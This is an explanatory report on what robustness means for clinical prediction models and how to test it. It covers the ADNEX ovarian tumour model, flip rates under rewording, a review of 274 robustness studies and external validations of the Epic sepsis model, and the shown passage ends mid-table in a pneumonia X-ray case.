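# What robustness means in clinical machine learning, and how to test whether a model stays stable when its input changes

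## What it means for a clinical model to be robust

In clinical machine learning, robustness is the extent to which a specified property of a model holds under a specified change. The property might be the model's accuracy across a whole hospital or its decision about one patient. The change might be a move to another country, a blood test that is missing because nobody ordered it, a tampered image, or a doctor's different phrasing of a question. Medical researchers use "robustness" for all of these and others. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji et al., 2025) found eight separate concepts of robustness across 274 studies. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model is "robust" unless they also know what was changed and what was expected to stay the same.

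### From a patient's details to a decision

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical prediction model as a way of combining several facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate a risk. This can be the risk that the patient has a disease now or that an outcome will occur later.

ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, is a useful example because it is simple enough to understand. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) lists its nine inputs. Three are clinical: the woman's age, the level of a protein called CA125 in her blood, and whether she is at a specialist cancer centre. The other six come from an ultrasound scan and include the largest diameter of the mass and the proportion of it that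 is solid. A regression formula turns the nine inputs into a probability for each of five tumour types. The model's score is the total risk of malignancy, which is the sum of the probabilities of the four malignant types.

Doctors need a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision. For ADNEX, they often use 10%. The surgeon plans an advanced cancer operation for scores at or above 10% and a conservative one for lower scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain that using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two women with the same tumour and the same ADNEX score of 12% could get different operations depending on where they live.

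Researchers test the model on patients whose diagnosis they know and whose data were not used to build it. Van Calster and colleagues use 894 women who joined a study between 2015 and 2019, years after the developers had finished collecting data. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. It put the other 316 in the low-risk group, of whom 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, which here is (414 + 296) ÷ 894, or 0.79. It counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, which is one reason Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on it.

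AUROC, the other common measure, doesn't use a threshold. It compares every woman who has a malignant tumour with every woman who has a benign one, and is the share of these pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher score. Here there are 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher score in 91% of them, an AUROC of 0.91. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

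AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the scores change in ways that would matter a great deal in a clinic. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. But no woman could then score above 1%, so none would get the cancer operation at a 10% threshold.

Models need testing on new patients because they fit chance patterns in their development data as well as real ones, so their results on those data overstate how well they perform. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. A model built on all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and scored each one on its own sample, the AUROCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied the development data, while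 external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting and so begins to address robustness.

### A target, a modifier, and how much change to allow

People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, think this habit is what makes the word so slippery in machine learning. In their account robustness is always a relation between two things: a target, which ought to stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. Two further settings make the claim definite. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that are under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

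d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The "do" notation comes from the study of causality and means that someone sets M to the value m, as in an experiment, instead of observing it there. The expression T | do(M = m) is the target after that intervention, and d is a measure of distance suited to the target. The line means that the target would move by no more than α under any allowed change, whether or not anyone carries that change out.

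The definition applies most naturally to moving a model to new hospitals, the usual case of distribution shift. The modifier is the hospital and the target is a measure of performance. Barreñada and colleagues pooled external validations of ADNEX from 43 centres in 18 countries and found an average AUROC of 0.93, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which a new centre's result should fall) of 0.85 to 0.98. The bottom of that range is 0.08 below the average, so ADNEX counts as robust with a tolerance of 0.10 but not with a tolerance of 0.05.

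With missing data, the modifier is the set of inputs that the model receives. ADNEX has a second version for women without a CA125 result, and across 12 studies it too had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling benign from malignant tumours. For telling the malignant types apart, however, Barreñada and colleagues found the version with the blood test better. The loss of one input therefore leaves one target standing and damages another. (The comparison is kinder than many real cases, since the developers wrote a separate formula for the gap. Deleting a value from a model that expects it is a harsher test.)

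An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone makes to the input deliberately. Freiesleben and Grote mention attacks on skin-cancer models in which someone adds invisible noise to a photograph of a mole, and the model then labels the mole a malignant tumour with high confidence. The modifier is the image's pixels, the domain contains only changes too small for a person to see, and the attacker searches that domain for the most harmful change. Researchers usually want to know how much of its accuracy the model keeps.

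When the modifier is a rewording that preserves a question's meaning, the target is a single answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks at a chest X-ray and answers "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but "Yes" when asked whether the same X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which is what pneumothorax means. The tolerance for any one patient is zero, because a yes-or-no answer either stays the same or flips. A tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the state of the lung. The other examples mostly concern whether the model is still right often enough, whereas this one concerns whether its answers about the same patient agree, a property this report calls stability.

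Showing that a model is robust for one pairing of target and modifier provides very little evidence that it is robust for another. A model that performs well across hospitals may still change its output when a doctor replaces a word with its synonym, and no amount of external validation would reveal this. Freiesleben and Grote note that every model does badly on some population, so it makes little sense to claim robustness over an unlimited domain.

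Stability is not always desirable. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers manipulated diagnostic markers to check that the output tracked clinically meaningful information. A risk estimate that stayed the same however bad the markers became would be stable but useless. Anyone claiming that a model is robust therefore needs a medical reason why the target should stay stable.

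### How this differs from generalization

Generalization, in the standard sense, means low error on unseen cases from the same source as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote consider it necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because it only assures performance while conditions stay the same. Suppose that doctors at one hospital write notes on their X-rays, and that a COVID-19 model learns to rely on the notes and largely ignores the lungs. The model passes its test on new X-rays from that hospital because they carry the same kind of notes, but it fails at hospitals where doctors don't write on X-rays.

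Some researchers use the term "out-of-distribution generalization" when the data change. Freiesleben and Grote object that this term does not specify which new distribution the model should handle or how large a drop in performance would count as failure. They also object that it concerns only performance, while their definition of robustness allows the target to be an explanation or an individual prediction. This last objection is the one that matters for stability, because whether a patient gets the same answer twice is a separate question from how well the model performs.

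Their claim that robustness requires generalization doesn't quite fit their own formula. A model that answers "no" for every patient never changes its answer, so it fully meets the definition when the target is the prediction. They reply, in effect, that robustness is relative to the model's initial behaviour and is worth analysing only once the model works under ordinary conditions. That seems right as a rule of practice, but it means that a stability result is close to meaningless on its own, and an accuracy result should always accompany it.

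### Counting the decisions that change

The simplest measure of stability is the flip rate, the share of patients whose decision changes after a perturbation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical models before hospitals use them, write it out for a model with a score and a threshold (and go on to average it over several perturbations and attach a pass mark). Let f(x) be the score for a patient's input x, let φ(x) be the same input after the perturbation, and let τ be the threshold. The decision is 1 if the score reaches τ and 0 if it does not. Then

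flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[decision on xᵢ ≠ decision on φ(xᵢ)],

where n is the number of patients and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In words: run every patient through twice, count the disagreements, and divide by the number of patients. The correct diagnosis appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 patients correctly. Someone then rewords the patients' descriptions without changing their meaning, and five correct classifications become wrong while five wrong ones become correct.

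| | Correct after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose rewording the input changes a model's decision for ten patients in a hundred, with five decisions going from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Accuracy is 85% before and after the rewording because the gains and losses cancel (5 − 5 = 0), so a study that reported only accuracy would miss these changes. The flip rate is 10% because it counts changes in both directions (5 + 5 = 10).

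The true flip rate could have been higher. When a model chooses between two decisions, every flip involves a wrong decision either before or after the input changes. At 85% accuracy, 15 of every 100 decisions are wrong before the change and 15 after, so accuracy can stay the same with a flip rate as high as 30%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests for language models, also notes that accuracy limits the flip rate.

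Gains and losses also cancel out in tests of real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long stretches of meaningless made-up words before general exam questions and gave them to several large language models (LLMs), which answer questions in ordinary text. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's accuracy was unchanged to the nearest tenth of a point. However, its chance of answering each question correctly shifted by 4.3 percentage points on average, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. GPT-5.5, the steadiest of the models that answered without a reasoning step, lost 10 points on its worst-hit tenth. These were not medical questions, but average accuracy can hide losses on medical questions in the same way.

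*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, on 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, each with about five rewordings. The original model was right 78.7% of the time, but it changed its answer for at least one rewording on 74% of questions. After extra training aimed partly at consistency, accuracy rose to 91.4% and the share of questions with a changed answer fell to 13%. The accuracy figures alone don't show how often rewording a question changed the model's answer.

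The flips were concentrated where the model's probability of "yes" was close to 50%, the point at which its answer switches. A measure of the model's uncertainty distinguished the questions that flipped from those that didn't with an AUROC of about 0.82. With ADNEX, for example, if the threshold is 10%, a small change to the inputs can move a woman's score from 11% to below the threshold, while a woman with a score of 60% would remain above it. The flip rate therefore depends on where the threshold lies, how many patients have scores near it, and how far the perturbation moves each score.

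A low flip rate may come from a model that gives everybody nearly the same answer, and Sadanandan and Behzadan call such a model clinically useless. Answers can also change even when the input stays the same, because many LLMs choose their words partly at random. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, shuffling the answer options changed commercial models' answers about as often as asking again in the same order, with one clear exception. Without that repeat run, the experimenters could have mistaken ordinary randomness for an effect of the shuffling.

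A tester who uses several perturbations must also decide how to combine the results. An average-case measure takes the mean over all the allowed changes, while a worst-case measure uses the most damaging one. Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires the worst case because it applies "for every m". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a corresponding trade-off in training, where models built for the average case are accurate but brittle and models built for the worst case are robust but overly conservative. The choice of measure can change a reported result severalfold. If each of five harmless rewordings flips the decisions for a different four patients in a hundred, the average flip rate is 4%, but 20% of patients have a decision that at least one rewording would flip.

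## Eight meanings found in a review of 274 studies

Balendran and colleagues wanted to find out what medical researchers mean when they call a model robust. On 1 March 2023, they searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for machine-learning studies in healthcare with a form of "robust", "perturbation" or "noise" in the title. The search returned 8,585 records, or 6,920 without duplicates. They excluded 6,201 of these based on titles and abstracts, and added ten from other searches, for example of conference websites. They read the resulting 729 in full and kept 274, all about models that support decisions such as a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

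Most figures in the review count combinations of medical specialty, type of model, type of data and concept of robustness, rather than studies. The reviewers identified 526 such combinations in the 274 studies, so a study that tries several types of model counts several times. For instance, the supplement by Balendran and colleagues lists a 2022 study in which Booth and colleagues predicted stress among information workers. It used three types of model and dealt with three robustness problems, so it counts as nine combinations. The 15 combinations for imbalanced data come from only ten studies.

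| Concept | Stage in the model's life | Combinations (of 526) | A measure that studies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Data collection and preparation | 142 (27%) | Loss of performance between clean and altered inputs |
| Label noise | Data collection and preparation | 57 (11%) | Share of wrong labels that the method recovers |
| Missing data | Data collection and preparation | 21 (4%) | Loss of performance when inputs are absent |
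| Imbalanced data | Data collection and preparation | 15 (3%) | Average sensitivity over the classes |
| Feature extraction and selection | Development | 60 (11%) | Agreement of a feature's values under different conditions |
| Model specification and learning | Development | 81 (15%) | Average performance over several training runs |
| External data and domain shift | Validation and use | 110 (21%) | Performance on patients from a later period |
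| Adversarial attacks | Validation and use | 40 (8%) | Share of predictions that change |

The 27% for input perturbations is a share of work already about robustness, so it doesn't measure how often medical AI studies in general test for robustness.

### Problems that start in the data

Input perturbations are unintended changes that arise while an input is measured, stored or prepared, for example when a patient moves during a scan or software compresses an image. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) filtered the existing noise out of heart recordings from 2,678 people, then added real recordings of disturbances from body movement and shifting electrodes. The combined noise had between a tenth and a third of the signal's power.

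A neural network then sorted the recordings into normal ones and two kinds of abnormality. The experimenters measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the network's calls for a condition that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On clean recordings the network scored 0.70 or 0.79, depending on how they had converted the signal into an image. The score fell by up to 0.18 when a network trained on clean recordings was tested on noisy ones, and by less than 0.05 when the training recordings were noisy and the test recordings clean. A newer heart-rhythm classifier, in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, kept its accuracy above 96% under every disturbance its developers tried. Neither result shows how many individual diagnoses changed.

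Data may be missing by chance, or because a doctor saw no reason to order a test, in which case the gap itself carries information about the patient. Abdelhack et al. (2023), one of the studies in the review, tested random gaps, non-random gaps and the complete loss of an input.

Label noise is error in the answers from which a model learns. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, collected 804 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles according to biopsy. They also asked dermatologists to judge every image, about 21 per image on average, and took the majority verdict as a second label. The majority disagreed with the biopsy on 277 images, or 34%. (Doctors had found all of these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so they were harder than the usual run of moles.)

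| | Tested against dermatologists | Tested against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dermatologists' labels | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained on biopsy labels | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The most accurate network was trained and tested on the dermatologists' labels. Hekler and colleagues suspect that it learned the dermatologists' systematic mistakes and scored well because the test labels contained the same mistakes. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, models that classify tissue images tolerated about 10% wrong labels in a yes-or-no task and about 20% in tasks with more categories. The dermatologists' error rate was well above both figures.

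Imbalanced data means that one outcome is much rarer than the others. The review's example is a model by Iori and colleagues (2022) that predicts death from COVID-19, in data where 11% of patients died. A model that predicted survival for everybody would be right 89% of the time but would find none of the deaths. Average sensitivity reveals this failure, because such a model would score only 50%, the average of 100% for survivors and 0% for deaths.

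### Choices during development

A feature is a number that software computes from raw data, such as a tumour's volume or the roughness of its texture. Suter, Knecht and colleagues (2020), in *Radiomics for glioblastoma survival analysis in pre-operative MRI*, studied features for predicting survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They altered scans of 19 patients from one hospital to imitate the differences between hospitals, by lowering the resolution, widening the gaps between slices, adding noise, reducing the raw data per scan and slightly changing the outline of the tumour. A feature passed if its values agreed closely under each of these changes. Of 265,604 features, 11,306 passed, which is 4.3% (the paper gives 42.5%, evidently a misprint).

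Predictions also got much worse when Suter and colleagues moved models from one hospital's patients to patients from seven other centres. The AUROC for one-year survival fell by 0.56, to at most 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Using robust features and some clinical knowledge about which ones to prefer reduced the drop by only 21%.

*Radiomics-based preoperative survival prediction in newly diagnosed glioblastoma* reports a more encouraging result, and it shows that robustness can depend on whether we test a model's individual features or its risk grouping. Only one of the model's 13 texture features predicted survival consistently across a Japanese group of patients and a public collection, but the patients whom the model called high-risk died sooner in both test groups.

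Model specification and learning covers the choices made in training a model and the effects of chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and uses the cases in random order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained a network ten times on the same Stanford hospital records, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices. The network estimated each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next 30 days. Overall performance was stable across runs, but patients' positions in the risk ranking changed.

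To measure the movement, they used Kendall's tau. For two rankings of the same patients,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs,

so identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. For admissions due to diabetes, the average tau between runs of the network was 0.59. Ignoring ties, this means that two runs disagreed about which patient was at higher risk in roughly one pair out of five. Logistic regression, a simpler model, reached 0.91.

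The ranking matters because a care manager can telephone only a limited number of people each month. In the model for all emergency admissions, the gender mix of the 30 top-ranked patients varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. Averaging ten networks into one halved that variation and left the AUROC at 0.911. In this stability problem, the model changes while the patient's record stays fixed. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) adds that retraining mostly changes decisions for patients near the decision threshold, and that more training data reduces the problem. Rewording a question also mostly affects decisions near the threshold.

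### When the model meets new data or an attacker

External data and domain shift is the broadest of the eight concepts. Gruszauskas and colleagues (2009) tested a breast-ultrasound system on patients in South Korea and the United States, and Vargason and colleagues (2020) checked whether a blood test for autism still worked in people with allergies or digestive disorders. Other studies in the group changed the scanner settings or the angle of an MRI view. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so "robust to domain shift" is only slightly more specific than "robust".

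Adversarial attacks, unlike input perturbations, are deliberate. *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019) tests such attacks on models that infer diagnoses from clinical notes. It reports that replacing words and medical terms and removing adverbs easily altered the predictions while the notes kept their medical meaning. Keeping that meaning is hard to guarantee. For example, "not" is an adverb, and carelessly removing it would turn "not diabetic" into "diabetic".

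### The meaning follows the data

All 40 combinations for adversarial attacks involve deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. Thirty-six used images, three used heart signals and one used clinical notes. Balendran and colleagues explain this by the need for an attack to leave the input looking the same to a person. An attacker can change thousands of pixels without a person noticing, but a changed blood-test result is visible to anyone who reads it.

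Missing data is studied mainly in clinical records, which account for about 16 of its 21 combinations. Feature selection concerns researchers who have far more measurements than patients. Roughly 50 of its 60 combinations use either features computed from images or "omics" data, which are large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules. Public datasets also influence what researchers study. Lung medicine has more combinations than any other specialty, and the reviewers attribute this partly to a free collection of 108,948 chest X-rays.

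The measures follow a similar pattern. The supplement lists about two dozen, ranging from the loss of overall performance after a change to the agreement between different explanations of one prediction. It cites 53 studies for these measures, eight of which used a flip rate. Seven of the eight worked with images and the other with clinical notes, so none measured flips on the codes and laboratory values that make up most of a hospital record. Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) made a related measurement when predicting whether tuberculosis patients would keep to their treatment. They counted the predictions that changed when they swapped in a different model of similar performance.

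### How far to trust the eight categories

The search terms probably affected the ranking. "Perturbation" and "noise" are close to the names of two of the concepts, so studies of noisy inputs and noisy labels were more likely to be found than studies of missing values. Balendran and colleagues acknowledge that searching for "stability", "resilience", "reliability" or "vulnerability" might have produced different studies. The omission of "stability" matters most to readers interested in individual patients. The paper by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues has "instability" in its title and none of the three search words, so it must have been found through the additional searches.

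The review found only one study that attacked clinical notes, partly because its search missed others. *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2020) and *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) both attacked models that read hospital discharge summaries. Both appeared more than two years before the search date, but neither title contains a search word. Such work was still rare.

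The reviewers excluded papers that used "robust" in a vague or poorly defined way. That was sensible for building a classification, but it means the eight concepts describe careful usage, and we cannot tell from the review how common careless usage is. The reviewers also excluded papers that only proposed a new attack method, which lowers the count for adversarial attacks.

One reviewer derived the categories and refined them with a second reviewer, and some studies could have been put in a different category. For example, Anisetti and colleagues (2023) studied how data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, affects random forests, which combine many decision trees. The review puts this study under input perturbations and label noise. If the reviewer had put it under adversarial attacks, there would have been an exception to the rule that such attacks appear only with deep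 learning.

The review includes no studies of foundation models, which are large models, including LLMs, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. When Balendran and colleagues looked again in October 2024, they found only two eligible studies, both published after the original search. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models for tissue images and found that all had robustness deficits related to non-biological features, such as differences in laboratory procedure and scanner.

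Another kind of limit is that none of the eight categories is specific to stability. Each category specifies what changes, which Freiesleben and Grote call the modifier, but not what should stay the same, which they call the target. A study of whether a skin-lesion model stays accurate on rotated photographs therefore falls in the same category as a study of whether the model gives each lesion the same diagnosis after rotation.

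### A longer list for newer models

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 entries as background to its proposal that developers write down in advance what a model must withstand. The list has no counts because it comes from a commentary, but it covers the models that the review lacks.

Several entries are new. Knowledge robustness means that a model's medical knowledge withstands interference, such as false statements about a drug planted in the training data. Behavioural robustness means consistency over a continuing interaction with people or other models. Component robustness applies to the separate parts of a system that combines several models. Uncertainty-aware robustness includes indicating when information is missing. For example, a model given a chest X-ray and a question about a knee injury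 should respond that it cannot answer from the information provided.

Xian and colleagues also split the review's broadest category into separate entries for changes in equipment vendor, disease prevalence and patient groups, and for changes over time. They have no entry for imbalanced data or the randomness of training, perhaps because most users of a foundation model never train one from scratch.

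Entries in the two lists overlap because some name a cause, some a stage and some a way of scoring. A chatbot that gives a patient different advice after a typo fails at natural robustness, deployment-stage robustness and instance robustness. Instance robustness is the closest entry to stability. Xian and colleagues define it as consistent performance on a single case under changes that preserve the right answer. A model that replaces one wrong diagnosis with another can meet this definition, because it performs equally badly both times, even though it gives the patient two different answers.

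## A sepsis warning model moved to another hospital

Hundreds of American hospitals have installed the same sepsis model, so it is one of the best-documented cases of a clinical model under distribution shift. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Doctors need to treat it early but often can't recognize it while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

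### The validation in Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by the journalist Jercich, reports that they counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

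| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 ÷ 2,552) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right (843 ÷ 6,971). The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat this as the standard example of a model that passed its developer's tests and failed in use.

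The drop to 0.63 may not be due to the new hospital alone, because the researchers also changed how sepsis was defined and which alerts counted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier combined the hospital, the definition and the timing, and the 2021 result doesn't show how much each contributed to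 the drop.

Timing matters because the original model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a prediction based on the order partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Michigan researchers later tested the model using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

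Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning each hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63 and reduced false alarms only at the risk of missing still more cases. The 183 patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics in time are a better argument, but they make up 7% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to look into 6,971 alerts to find them, about 38 alerts per patient. The point about tuning deserves more weight, because fitting a model to local patients sometimes helps a great deal.

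At least one other external validation had a worse result than Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUROCs in external validations of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

### How hospitals differ

Distribution shift takes several forms, which harm a model in different ways. One is a shift in patient mix, where two hospitals treat different kinds of people, even if the same signs imply the same risk in both. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports how the original model performed at nine hospitals, across more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with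 it.

A shift in the relation between signs and outcome means that the same signs imply a different risk. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports such differences between the departments of a single institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, against 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with an association in all nine departments. (Part of the contrast may reflect patient numbers, since a small department yields fewer significant results even when the relation is the same.)

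A change in equipment or record-keeping changes the data even when the patients stay the same. Meyer, Carver and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of Postpartum Hemorrhage Prediction Models Using Electronic Health Record Data*, tested models that predict severe bleeding after childbirth. The models had reached an AUROC of 0.93 on births from 2002 to 2008, when staff estimated blood loss. In the newer records, staff had measured it, and even models Meyer and colleagues refitted to those records reached only 0.64.

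A shift in prevalence means that the condition is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose a model raises an alert for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alert for 90% of patients without it (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Sepsis in 10% of patients | Sepsis in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
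| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

In general, for a prevalence p,

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Correct alerts fall in proportion to the number of sepsis cases, while false alerts hardly change because most patients don't have sepsis at either hospital. The model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, so its AUROC can be identical. But six in seven alerts at the second hospital would be false, and nurses there might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

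### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It is built on decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

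| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan had the lowest share of correct alerts, even though sepsis was least common at MetroHealth and lower prevalence reduces that share. The reason was the model's specificity, which was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. By the formula above, roughly 40% of Michigan's alerts would have been correct with MetroHealth's specificity. Wong and colleagues point out that Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with sicker patients, who more often develop sepsis after admission. Sepsis that develops in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present when patients arrive at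 the emergency department.

Copying settings such as the alert threshold from another hospital is risky. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of sepsis cases. Laboratory routines also differed. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

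The revised model beat the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. But all four health systems had fine-tuned the revised model, so the study doesn't show how well it performs at a new hospital without tuning. Tuttle and colleagues tested it without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, well within the range at the tuned sites.

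That figure is based on one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had few chances to get a high score. When the researchers instead took the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after each one, and in a simulation of this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Wong and colleagues also evaluated every prediction separately, using a different method with a 12-hour window, and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85.

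The definition of sepsis has a large effect too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the revised model in the background at nine hospitals in Massachusetts's Mass General Brigham system. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions they used. Only the definition changed, yet the spread is almost as wide as the one between Wong and colleagues' four sites. The stricter definition and timing probably explain much of the original model's apparent collapse in Michigan.

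### An X-ray model that recognized the hospital

A model can also look better than it is by exploiting differences between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from Indiana for external validation. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

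A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. In the pooled data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUROC of 0.861.

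The network could have followed such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right indicated the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% of the total had pneumonia. The researchers varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

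| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
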